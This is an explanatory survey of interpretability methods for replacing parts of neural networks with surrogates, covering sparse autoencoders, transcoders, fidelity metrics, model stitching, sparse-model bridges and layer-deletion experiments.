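# Where to cut a neural network when replacing part of it with an interpretable surrogate

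## What it means to replace part of a network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. The network's own parts are often hard to understand, so researchers replace one or more of them with a simpler model that does nearly the same job, and study that model instead. They have to decide where the replaced part begins and ends. It can be one small component or the entire network.

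Any explanation obtained this way directly explains only the substitute. It holds for the original only if the substitute is faithful, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out. Researchers use "faithful" in several senses, and a substitute can be faithful in one sense but fail badly in another.

### A network as a chain of functions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) and produces another, and the numbers along the way are the network's activations. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, write the network as a chain: the input is a₀ = x, each later vector is aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁), and the last function gives the prediction. A chain of functions comes apart at any link. Cutting it in two places leaves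 a front, a middle stretch and a back:

original(x) = back(segment(front(x)))

The *segment* is the part that the researcher takes out, and the *cut* is the choice of where it begins and ends. The *surrogate* is the simpler model that goes in its place. The result is the *replacement model*:

replacement(x) = back(surrogate(front(x)))

The front and back of the network keep their original weights. When only one segment is replaced, the surrogate therefore receives exactly the activations that the segment would have received, and any difference in the final output comes from the surrogate.

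Transformers, the design behind most current language models, complicate this a little. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector. Each token position then has a running sum of vectors, called the *residual stream*. Attention layers alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, and each layer reads from the stream and adds its output back in. Attention layers move information between positions, while MLP layers process each position separately. At the end, a linear map turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. An attention layer consists of several heads. Elhage and colleagues showed that these heads work independently and add their outputs, so a single head can be removed cleanly.

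Layers only add to the stream, so a copy of it bypasses the segment, and the back of the network receives that copy plus the segment's contribution. Strictly, "segment" in the formula covers both the copy and the contribution, but when the segment is a head or an MLP, researchers fit the surrogate to the contribution alone.

### The cuts in order of size

| Segment | What stays original | What has to match at the edges |
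|---|---|---|
| One attention head | All other heads, all MLPs | The vector the head adds to the stream at each position |
| One MLP | All attention, all other MLPs | The vector the MLP adds, given the stream it reads |
| Every MLP | All attention, the embedding and the final map | The output of each MLP, at every layer |
| Everything before a given layer | That layer and all later ones | The whole residual stream where that layer begins |
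| The whole network | Nothing | The final output only |

Replacing every MLP means taking out many segments at once, with the original attention layers left in between. Researchers usually fit the surrogates to activations from the original network, but once all of them are in place, each surrogate after the first receives activations that earlier surrogates have distorted. These inputs are out of distribution, or unlike those used for fitting. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Circuit Tracing* that errors can therefore compound from layer to layer.

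When the cut comes before a given layer, the surrogate replaces everything earlier in the network, so it must compute the complete residual stream from the raw tokens. Model stitching makes the same kind of cut, but replaces the earlier part with the early layers of another trained network.

When a surrogate replaces the whole network, only its outputs are compared with the original's. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual method, which is to run the opaque model on a set of inputs, record its outputs, and fit a linear model or a decision tree to them. The simple model will rarely match the original on every input, so many methods require a match only near one input of interest. Poyiadzi and colleagues call the size of that region coverage. A smaller region allows a simpler surrogate at the same fidelity, but it can also change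 the explanation. In one of their toy experiments, the first input variable had a positive weight in a surrogate fitted over a wide region and a negative weight in one fitted over a narrower region around the same point. A whole-network surrogate therefore needs a stated range of inputs as well as a cut.

### Sparse features

A surrogate would be unnecessary if the original neurons had clear meanings, but most do not. In one small language model, a single neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and the usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. It therefore stores each concept as a direction in activation space, and every neuron takes part in many concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues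 (2026) write the hypothesis as x = Σ aⱼfⱼ, where x is an activation vector and the fⱼ are concept directions. There are far more of these directions than dimensions of x, and nearly all the coefficients aⱼ are zero on any given input.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. Its encoder turns the activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder multiplies each number by a learned direction and adds up the results. Each entry in the list is a *feature*. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept, and that a person studying an input needs to look only at the few features active on it. The list can be very long; in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.

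An SAE is an unusual surrogate because it approximates its own input, so the segment it replaces is just the identity function. A transcoder has the same sparse design but replaces a real computation, predicting an MLP's output from the MLP's input. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) admits to having underestimated how large a step it was to go from SAEs to transcoders. A description of what the activations contain can be awkward without being misleading, whereas a model of a computation can produce the right outputs through the wrong mechanism.

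### Local and end-to-end training

*Local training* fits the surrogate at the edge of its segment. Writing h for front(x), it minimises

‖segment(h) − surrogate(h)‖² + a sparsity penalty

where the penalty grows with the activity of the features. For an SAE, segment(h) is just h. *End-to-end training* ignores the edge and looks at the far end of the network. It minimises the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the predictions of the original and those of the replacement model, again with a sparsity penalty. The back of the network stays frozen, so only the surrogate can change.

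Braun and colleagues compared locally trained and end-to-end SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They picked SAEs that did almost the same damage to the model's predictions. The locally trained SAE had 69.4 features active on average and the end-to-end SAE had only 27.5, but the end-to-end SAE made the later layers' activations differ much more from the original ones. When Braun and colleagues added a penalty for this difference, the resulting SAE had 36.8 active features, did slightly less damage to the predictions, and kept the late layers' activations about as close to the originals as the locally trained SAE did.

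The drift occurs because more than one path of activations through the network leads to nearly the same prediction, and a loss on outputs alone scores these paths almost equally. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) gives this reason for using both losses together. It also proposes saving compute by training locally first and using the combined loss only for the last 25 million tokens.

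### Measuring the fit

*Reconstruction error* is the average squared distance between the surrogate's output and the segment's. Researchers usually divide it by the error of always guessing the mean activation, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the guess. One minus this number is the share of variance explained. This share can make a surrogate look better than it is when a few directions hold most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction holds about 99.9% of the variance in the middle of Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model. Their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. A surrogate can also score well without finding the right features. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic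 of their two set-ups, three of four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the features.

*Increase in loss* measures the effect on the whole network. A language model's cross-entropy loss is low when it gives high probability to the token that actually comes next, and the increase is the replacement model's loss minus the original's. Since a raw increase of, say, 0.1 means little to most readers, many papers report a *share of loss recovered* instead. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, defines it as

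(L_baseline − L_replacement) / (L_baseline − L_original)

where the baseline loss comes from setting the activations to zero.

A surrogate's score depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose the original model has a loss of 3.0 and the replacement model has a loss of 3.5. If zeroing the activations raises the loss to 13.0, the surrogate has recovered 9.5 of 10 points, or 95%. If filling in the average activation raises the loss only to 4.0, the same surrogate has recovered 0.5 of 1 point, or 50%. Zeroing the residual stream damages a language model so badly that almost any surrogate scores well against that baseline.

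Gao and colleagues make this objection against their own result. Their largest SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss on the zero baseline, yet with the SAE in place the model predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They prefer this second measure, the share of pretraining compute recovered, which is much stricter. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, report it for a small language model whose weights they split into sparse pieces. The original model had a loss of 2.71. A version with a loss of 2.72 recovered 82.4% of the compute, and one with a loss of 2.84 recovered 26.9%. Late in training, a large amount of extra compute reduces loss only slightly, so a small gap in loss can correspond to a large gap in ability.

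*Agreement on the most likely next token* is how often the original and the replacement model rank the same token first. It depends on the text. To filter out trivial cases, Ameisen and colleagues kept only those that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Their largest replacement for the MLPs of an 18-layer model agreed with the original in half of these cases. Agreement would presumably have been higher on easier text.

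*Sparsity*, written L0, is the average number of features active at once. A low L0 shortens explanations but has no value by itself. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could reconstruct activations perfectly with an L0 of 1 by giving every activation vector its own feature, yet be completely uninformative.

*Ratings of interpretability* now come mostly from language models, since nobody can read millions of features by hand. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024), a model writes a description of a feature from 40 short excerpts that activate it. A scoring model then uses the description to pick out which other excerpts activate the feature (detection), or to judge whether the marked tokens in an excerpt are the ones that activate it (fuzzing). In simulation, an older method, a model predicts how strongly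 the feature activates at each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

A feature can be easy to describe, and so get a high rating, without the network having learned anything that corresponds to it. When Korznikov and colleagues held parts of an SAE at or near their random starting values, its features scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports similar fuzzing scores for SAEs on trained and randomised transformers.

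### Same outputs, same values, same steps

Someone who presents a surrogate may be claiming that the replacement model gives the same outputs as the original, that it produces the same intermediate values at the edge of the segment and in the layers after it, or that the surrogate gets its result by the same steps as the segment. Loss and token agreement test the claim about outputs, and reconstruction error tests the claim about values. None of the measures above tests the claim about steps directly.

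Sorting algorithms show why the distinction matters. Given the list 4, 3, 2, 1, insertion sort moves one number at a time into its place among those already sorted, so just before the last step the list is 2, 3, 4, 1. Merge sort sorts each half and then combines the halves, so just before the last step the list is 3, 4, 1, 2. Both algorithms return 1, 2, 3, 4, and their outputs also match on every other list of numbers, so testing outputs cannot reveal that they work differently.

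Suppose we stop both algorithms before the last step, write a 5 into the first slot, and let them finish. Insertion sort returns 1, 5, 3, 4 and merge sort returns 1, 2, 5, 4. This is a *perturbation test*, in which we change an internal quantity in both systems and see whether the effects agree.

A surrogate is *mechanistically faithful* if it computes its result by the same steps as the segment it replaces. Ameisen and colleagues measure this by how closely the original model's responses to perturbations match those of the model containing the surrogate. Causal abstraction, a formal theory of when one causal model counts as a simplified version of another, treats this property more exactly.

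Matching intermediate values makes a surrogate more likely to compute its output the same way as the original. Olah observes that if two sorting algorithms had to agree on the contents of memory after every step, they would probably have to be the same algorithm. This is a good reason to prefer small segments, since each extra edge is one more place where the surrogate has to agree with the original. But a surrogate can still use a different method inside its own segment. Olah gives a preliminary example in which a layer computes the absolute value of each of its inputs. This needs only two simple neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative. Olah trained a transcoder on this layer and made 5% of the training data a single repeated point, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder developed a feature that detects this point and outputs the answer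 for it, which the original layer does not have. This shortcut lowers the sparsity penalty because it uses one active feature instead of three.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue for a stricter test, which they apply to pieces of the network's own weights. The output should stay the same when any combination of the supposedly unimportant pieces is removed, not only when all of them are removed together. Suppose two pieces push the output in opposite directions and cancel. Removing both changes nothing, so a looser test would treat both as unimportant, but removing either one alone changes the output. By the stricter standard, both pieces are part of how the network works on that input, and an explanation that omits them is wrong even though it predicts the output correctly.

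## Stitching two networks together at a chosen layer

Model stitching joins the front of one trained network to the back of another. The result is no easier to interpret than the originals, because the inserted part is also a neural network. But researchers test it as they often test an interpretable surrogate, by checking whether the later layers still produce good outputs, and stitching experiments show how much this test can miss.

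### The procedure

The *sender* is the network that supplies the front, and the *receiver* is the network that supplies the back. An experiment runs as follows:

1. Train both networks and freeze all their weights.
2. Choose a layer in each network and cut there.
3. Connect the sender's layers before the cut to the receiver's layers after it through a new map T. This map is *affine*, which means that it multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector.
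4. Train T and nothing else.
5. Measure the accuracy of the stitched network on test data and compare it with the receiver's own accuracy.

The stitched network is therefore

stitched(x) = back_receiver(T(front_sender(x)))

The replaced segment is everything in the receiver before the cut, and the surrogate is the sender's front layers followed by T. Most studies use image classifiers. In a convolutional network, the activations form a grid with one vector at each position, and T applies the same affine map at every position. In a transformer, T applies the same map to every token.

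Some map is necessary because two networks can compute the same features and still store them in a different order. But a map that is too powerful could make up for features the sender failed to compute. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, checked for this by using an untrained network with random weights as the sender. The stitched network did badly, especially when the cut came late, so an affine map cannot make up for an untrained sender. When they instead retrained all the receiver's later layers, the stitched network could perform about as well with a random sender as with a trained one.

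### What a successful stitch seemed to show

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced stitching layers in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They wanted to know whether two representations are equivalent, meaning that both capture the same visual information.

Bansal and colleagues used stitching to test whether each successful network works in its own way inside (the "snowflakes" picture) or all of them learn roughly the same internal representations (the "Anna Karenina" picture). Their results favoured the second picture, in which one network's front should work in another. They trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, with different random starting weights. These pairs could be joined at every layer they tried, with at most about 3 percentage points of extra error. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection,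 fronts trained without labels worked in a network trained with labels, with at most 5 points of extra error. A front trained on 25,000 images even improved a receiver trained on 10,000.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, independently reached a similar result, but they distinguished representational similarity, which compares the geometry of two sets of activations, from functional similarity, which is whether one network can do its task with the other's activations. One experiment showed that the two can differ. They stitched a network to itself, starting with a T that changed nothing, then trained T to lower centred kernel alignment (CKA), a standard measure of geometric similarity, while keeping the network's outputs right. CKA fell from 1 to below 0.7, and accuracy hardly moved. The later layers evidently work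 about as well on activations quite unlike their usual ones.

### Where the cut falls

The effect of depth varies across these experiments. Bansal and colleagues trained a network only to tell animals from objects and used it as the sender for a ten-class receiver. The first half of its layers worked as well as the receiver's own, but the later layers did worse. This fits the common view that early layers compute general features such as edges and curves, while late layers compute features specific to the task. The amount of training data mattered most in the middle layers. Csiszárik and colleagues, however, got their worst result by cutting right after the first convolutional layer of a ResNet-20, where the stitched network reached 80% of the receiver's accuracy.

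These experiments all joined a layer to its counterpart at the same depth. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) dropped that restriction. They trained 16 small residual networks on CIFAR-10 and, for all 256 ordered pairs, stitched every block of the sender into every block of the receiver. A sender layer fitted nearly every receiver layer at the same relative depth or earlier, whereas it should fit only one, or perhaps a few neighbouring ones, if each layer does a distinct job. Activations from near the end of one network could enter near the start of another, pass through most of the processing a second time, and still give high accuracy. Stitching an early sender layer into a late receiver layer worked much less well.

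Hernandez and colleagues offered two explanations. Networks may discard detail layer by layer until little but the class of the image remains, in which case T only has to pass on the class. Or T may produce unrealistic activations that the receiver still classifies correctly, which they called the hacking hypothesis. To test this hypothesis, they measured how far the stitched activations were from those the receiver normally gets. The distances usually favored hacking, but the effect was too small and irregular to be conclusive.

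### Training the map on the task or on the activations

Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, found better evidence for hacking by comparing two ways of fitting T. *Task-loss matching* picks the map that gives the best final answers:

minimise over T: E[ loss( back_receiver(T(front_sender(x))), y ) ]

Here y is the correct label and E is the average over the data. *Direct matching* picks the map whose output lies closest to the receiver's own activations at the cut:

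minimise over T: E[ ‖ T(front_sender(x)) − front_receiver(x) ‖ ]

Direct matching is a form of local training. Task-loss matching is a form of end-to-end training, and it differs from the end-to-end training of sparse autoencoders only in its target, which is usually the label rather than the original model's prediction. Csiszárik and colleagues tried both targets and found the results were highly correlated.

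Balogh and Jelasity trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers (ViT-Ti) on CIFAR-10. They stitched each network to itself at every pair of blocks and checked which sender layer gave the best accuracy at each cut. Any sensible measure of similarity should rank the layer itself first, since a T that changes nothing reproduces the network exactly. They also stitched together different networks of the same design and checked whether the best match was at the same depth.

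| Method | Same network, ResNet-18 | Same network, ViT-Ti | Different networks, ResNet-18 | Different networks, ViT-Ti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-loss matching | 63.75% | 24.17% | 35.28% | 10.00% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.39% | 11.85% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.11% | 34.81% |

Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time for the eight ResNet blocks and 8.3% for the twelve transformer blocks. The failures within a single network are striking because task training started from the direct-matching solution, which passes the test every time, and then moved T away from it. Many of the stitched networks were about as accurate as the original, so small differences presumably decided which layer ranked first. The measure is therefore flawed, since it gives distant layers nearly the same score as identical ones.

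Balogh and Jelasity's explanation is that task training makes T produce out-of-distribution activations. As with end-to-end sparse autoencoders, a loss on outputs alone lets the activations drift from their usual values. To test this, they trained a detector for each layer to tell its normal activations from unusual ones, and scored how well it separated stitched activations from normal ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. After task training, many layer pairs scored close to 1, even though the stitched networks were mostly very accurate. Stitching some layers to themselves also produced out-of-distribution activations. With direct matching, only stitches with activations in the normal range were accurate.

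Balogh and Jelasity still consider task-loss matching useful evidence that two representations are *not* similar, because even a very permissive test can fail. But Csiszárik and colleagues found that training T from a random start sometimes got stuck at a poor solution, so a failed stitch may mean only that training missed a good map.

### Stitching a front that has the wrong information

An out-of-distribution activation could still carry the right information in an odd form. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) therefore built senders that could not have the information the receiver normally uses.

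Smith and colleagues used a receiver that classified greyscale handwritten digits with 99.0% accuracy. The sender had learned to name the colour of plain coloured images without digits. They assigned each of the ten colours to one digit class and trained T on the coloured images. The stitched network reached 100% accuracy at every cut, so by the usual standard, a network that had learned only colour was fully compatible with one that had learned only shape.

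They then replaced the sender's activations with thousands of noisy copies of each of ten random vectors, one for each class. These also stitched successfully into a digit classifier. In another experiment, they stitched a digit classifier to itself but shifted the labels by one, so that an image of a 0 had to be classified as a 1. This worked too, especially at later cuts, even though the network must represent a 0 and a 1 differently to tell them apart.

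Linear algebra explains why this is easy. Take the simplest case, in which T acts on a single vector. Let μ₁, …, μ₁₀ be the centres of ten clusters of activations, and let t₁, …, t₁₀ be activations that the receiver assigns to the ten digits. Ten random points in a space of many dimensions are almost always affinely independent, meaning that none of them lies in the flat surface through the others. There is then a matrix W and a vector b with

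Wμₖ + b = tₖ for every k from 1 to 10

If the clusters are tight enough, nearly every point lands close to its target and the receiver classifies it correctly, whether the clusters came from colours, digits or random numbers. Smith and colleagues consider clustering the most plausible explanation of their results, and accuracy did fall when they spread the noise clusters out.

Their larger experiments, on 50-layer residual networks, show how much it matters where the network is cut. The table gives the percentage of top predictions that were correct. "Stylised" is a network trained on ImageNet pictures with altered textures, so that it has to rely on shape.

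| Sender → receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 2 | Before block 3 | Before block 4 | Before block 5 | Before the final classifier | Accuracy to beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustered noise → ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet, 10 classes → birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| ImageNet → stylised | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
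| Stylised → ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |

Stitching is generally easier at late cuts, because a good sender has already sorted its inputs into classes by then and the receiver has little left to do except identify the class. A network trained on photographs can therefore supply the front of a birdsong classifier, but only at the last cut. The stylised network fails at every cut, perhaps because it separates its own classes less well.

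The experiments with plain colours, noise and birdsong train T on a task that the receiver never learned, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, so they are arguably not ordinary stitching. Smith and colleagues also ran the ordinary version, using coloured images of digits in which the colour always matched the digit. A sender trained to use colour and ignore shape was fully compatible with a receiver that used shape. Some information about shape could have leaked through the sender in that version, but the experiments without digits rule this out as a general explanation for the compatibility.

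The same reasoning applies to interpretable surrogates. If the back half of a network still works after a replacement, the surrogate's activations lead to the right outputs on the test data, but they may not carry the same information as the original segment's activations. Even an affine map, which is far less flexible than a typical surrogate, could join noise to a digit classifier. A surrogate trained end to end has more ways to succeed for the wrong reasons, and several transcoders trained together can also compensate for one another's errors. Causal abstraction has a related problem when the maps between two models are too flexible.

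### Testing the inputs as well as the outputs

Direct matching does not fully solve the problem. If two cues always occur together in the data, a network that uses one can have activations that closely match those of a network that uses the other. The difference can show up only on inputs where one cue appears without the other.

Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a way to generate such inputs. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations at the cut are almost the same as for x:

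‖front_sender(x′) − front_sender(x)‖ / ‖front_sender(x)‖ ≤ ρ

where ρ is a small tolerance. The sender cannot distinguish x′ from x, but another network might. They then train T on the new inputs, using the receiver's own response to x′ as the target, and test the stitched network on ordinary images. They call ordinary stitching a test of *forward compatibility* and add *backward compatibility*, which requires inputs that look the same to the sender to look the same to the receiver too.

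Suppose the sender identifies cats by one coloured pixel added to every cat picture. An input x′ with the right pixel and noise everywhere else can then give the same activations as a real cat picture. A receiver that detects the cats themselves will respond to x′ in some unrelated way, so T learns from useless targets and the stitched network fails on real pictures. The test needs the receiver's response as its target because training T on the original labels would leave the receiver's response to x′ out of the loss and hide the mismatch.

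Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four senders into the same receiver on CIFAR-10: the receiver itself, a copy trained from different random weights, a network trained mostly without labels, and a network that relied on added pixels. Ordinary stitching showed high similarity in the deep layers for all four, even with direct matching. Under the two-way test, similarity fell more sharply for each successive sender in this list, and for the last it quickly dropped to chance.

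The test also detects shortcuts that T learns by itself. In another experiment, neither network had been trained on images with the added pixels, but T had. With ordinary stitching, T learned to use the pixels to improve its match. The two-way test greatly reduced this effect, often almost to zero. A 2023 stitching study had found that robust networks, which train on images altered to fool them, were similar to ordinary ones. Using the two-way test, Athanasiadis and colleagues instead found mismatches between the two kinds, and the highest similarity was between two robust networks.

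They also tried a third objective, which matches the receiver's activations at the cut and at later layers, much like the extra penalty Braun and colleagues used for sparse autoencoders. No objective was best for every architecture. The objectives that gave higher similarity also tended to let T exploit more unfamiliar cues. There is no independent measure of "true" similarity to decide between them, and the experiments cover only image classifiers. Still, the two-way test rejects cases that a good test should reject but ordinary stitching accepts.

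### Bridges to a sparse network

Stitching helps with interpretation when one of the two networks is easy to understand. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried to build such a network by forcing most of its weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, and in the sparsest models about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has few enough connections for a person to follow.

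They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it while everything else was held at its average activation. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another indicates whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string.

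A sparse model trained separately may not work like any dense model that people use. Gao and colleagues therefore trained some sparse models together with *bridges* to an existing dense model. A bridge sits before every attention layer and every MLP. Each has an encoder that turns dense activations into sparse ones and a decoder that does the reverse. The decoder is linear, and the encoder applies a linear map and then keeps only the largest values.

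Write dᵢ and sᵢ for the dense and sparse models' residual streams at bridge i, and y for the dense model's prediction. Besides the usual loss for predicting text, training minimises three sums over all the bridges:

- **Matching activations:** NMSE(encodeᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(decodeᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ)
- **Dense front, sparse back:** KL(y, sparse_backᵢ(encodeᵢ(dᵢ)))
- **Sparse front, dense back:** KL(y, dense_backᵢ(decodeᵢ(sᵢ)))

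NMSE is the squared error divided by a measure of the target's size. The activation loss applies direct matching in both directions. The other two losses come from hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other. Bridges therefore combine both ways of fitting a stitch and apply them at many cuts at once. Unlike in ordinary stitching, one of the two networks, the sparse model, learns along with the bridges.

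If each of L layers can come from either the sparse model or the dense one, there are 2ᴸ possible combinations. Gao and colleagues would ideally train on all of them, but they use only those that switch models once. Replacing a segment in the middle of the dense model takes two switches, one into the sparse model and one back out, so their method doesn't train that case directly.

They tested the bridges by perturbing activations in four-layer models. In the sparse model they found a channel that records the type of quotation mark. They took the change in this channel between a double-quoted and a single-quoted string, sent it through the bridge, and added the result to the dense model's activations. Given a double-quoted string, the dense model became much more likely to close it with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, using a channel that records whether a line of code should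 end in a colon, also moved the dense model's prediction in the expected direction, but less steeply.

This is better evidence than a low loss, because an intervention designed in one model had the predicted effect in the other. However, Gao and colleagues chose the channels by hand, reported two cases, and called the results preliminary. The experiments suggest that the dense model's later layers respond to quotation type along the direction that the bridge supplies, but they do not show that the dense model computes quotation type by the same steps as the sparse one. Compute is another obstacle, since sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models only on narrow, important kinds of behaviour, such as deception.

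Later work has examined the sparse models themselves. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of their nonzero weights can be explained one at a time, which is not true of dense models. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication on simple English tasks, confirms that sparse models usually give smaller circuits and that these look interpretable, but finds that the search for a small circuit can produce one that the full model does not use.

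One test in the replication used a nonsense task in which a sentence about a man had to continue with "is" and a sentence about a woman with "when". The search still found a circuit that was right more than 95% of the time, using about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she". In another test, the search used only sentences whose two characters had different genders. When both characters had the same gender, the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits failed almost completely. Some nodes also responded to different things in the circuit than in the full model.

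The replication replaced the activations of removed nodes with zero rather than their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. It attributes the problem to the search method and leaves open whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. The problem still matters for anyone using bridges, because they substitute the sparse model for the dense one and then a small circuit for the sparse model.

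## Removing, swapping and simplifying whole layers at different depths

Stitching replaces a segment with part of another trained network. Researchers have also tried much cruder changes, such as deleting layers, reordering them, or replacing them with a single linear map. These experiments show which parts of a transformer tolerate a poor surrogate, though not what each layer computes. If deleting a layer barely raises the loss, a low loss with a surrogate in its place is only weak evidence that the surrogate is accurate.

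In this research, "layer" usually means a whole block, with both attention and an MLP. A block only adds to the residual stream, so deleting it is the same as replacing it with a surrogate that always outputs zero.

### Which layers a model can lose

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports an early test of deleting single layers from a transformer. Deleting the first layer seriously harmed the model's text prediction, but deleting any other layer made it almost imperceptibly worse.

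In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted each layer in turn from GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers, and also swapped each pair of neighbours. The altered models generally kept 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy without retraining. The first layer was again the exception. Swapping the last two layers did about as much damage in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. In the middle, swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues hypothesize that the earliest layers join tokens into words and names, the next ones build up features, layers past the halfway point turn these features into predictions, and the last layer sharpens the result, with fuzzy boundaries between these stages.

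Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, rearranged the middle of Llama2-7B, a model with 32 layers, again without retraining. From most to least harmful, the changes were:

1. replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one
2. skipping them
3. running them all on the same input and averaging the results
4. running them in reverse order
5. running them in random order
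6. running them side by side as in the third change, but feeding the average back in several times

Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a common way of representing information, because a middle layer can evidently use input from a layer other than the one that normally precedes it. But the layers must do different jobs, because copies of one could not replace the others. Using the copies worked worse than removing the layers, so a bad surrogate can do more harm than deletion.

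Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed far more. They worked with Llama-2, Qwen, Mistral and Phi-2 models of 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. For every possible run of n consecutive layers, they measured the angle between the residual stream before and after the run, then removed the run with the smallest angle. This was usually a run of deep layers just short of the last one. They then "healed" the model with a little fine-tuning. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed nearly flat until they had removed about 45–55% of the layers in Llama-2, 35% in Mistral-7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in Qwen, and then fell abruptly to chance.

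Healing changes the weights of the remaining layers, so a healed network is not strictly a replacement model, and its scores are weaker evidence about the original. MMLU was also less sensitive to missing layers than some other measures. Even after healing, the loss on ordinary web text rose steadily as more layers were removed. Llama-2-70B got worse at GSM8K (school maths problems) and HellaSwag (common sense) as soon as any layers were removed.

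### Reasoning breaks first

Later work confirms that deleting layers harms reasoning much more than it harms multiple-choice accuracy. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) deleted layers from Qwen3-8B, which can write out long reasoning before it answers. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, declined gradually, but its accuracy on AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, collapsed after one layer was deleted and was near zero once 10% of the layers were gone.

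Wang and colleagues also varied how many tokens the model could use for thinking, from 512 to 8,192. Here Qwen3-8B was less affected by the loss of one layer and still improved as the limit rose. With two or three layers missing, extra thinking hardly helped. Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples recovered part of the loss, but the gap to the intact model still widened as the limit rose.

One explanation is that small errors accumulate over a long answer. Damaged models did often fall into loops, repeating the same deduction or repeatedly doubting a correct answer. But Gromov and colleagues had found that MMLU accuracy stayed fairly flat even when the model had to write out its reasoning first, so answer length alone does not seem to be the problem. The other explanation is that some deleted layers perform computations necessary for reasoning.

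Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) give good evidence for the second explanation in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. They deleted single layers from Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A few layers were dispensable, including early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama. Deleting others sharply reduced performance in maths and coding but left summaries mostly good, and the depths of these layers varied with the model and the task. They also asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only the first token of the answer. Llama still did much worse without certain layers near the middle, even though errors could not build up over a long answer. Deleting layer 23 from Qwen made unbalanced parentheses much more common in its code.

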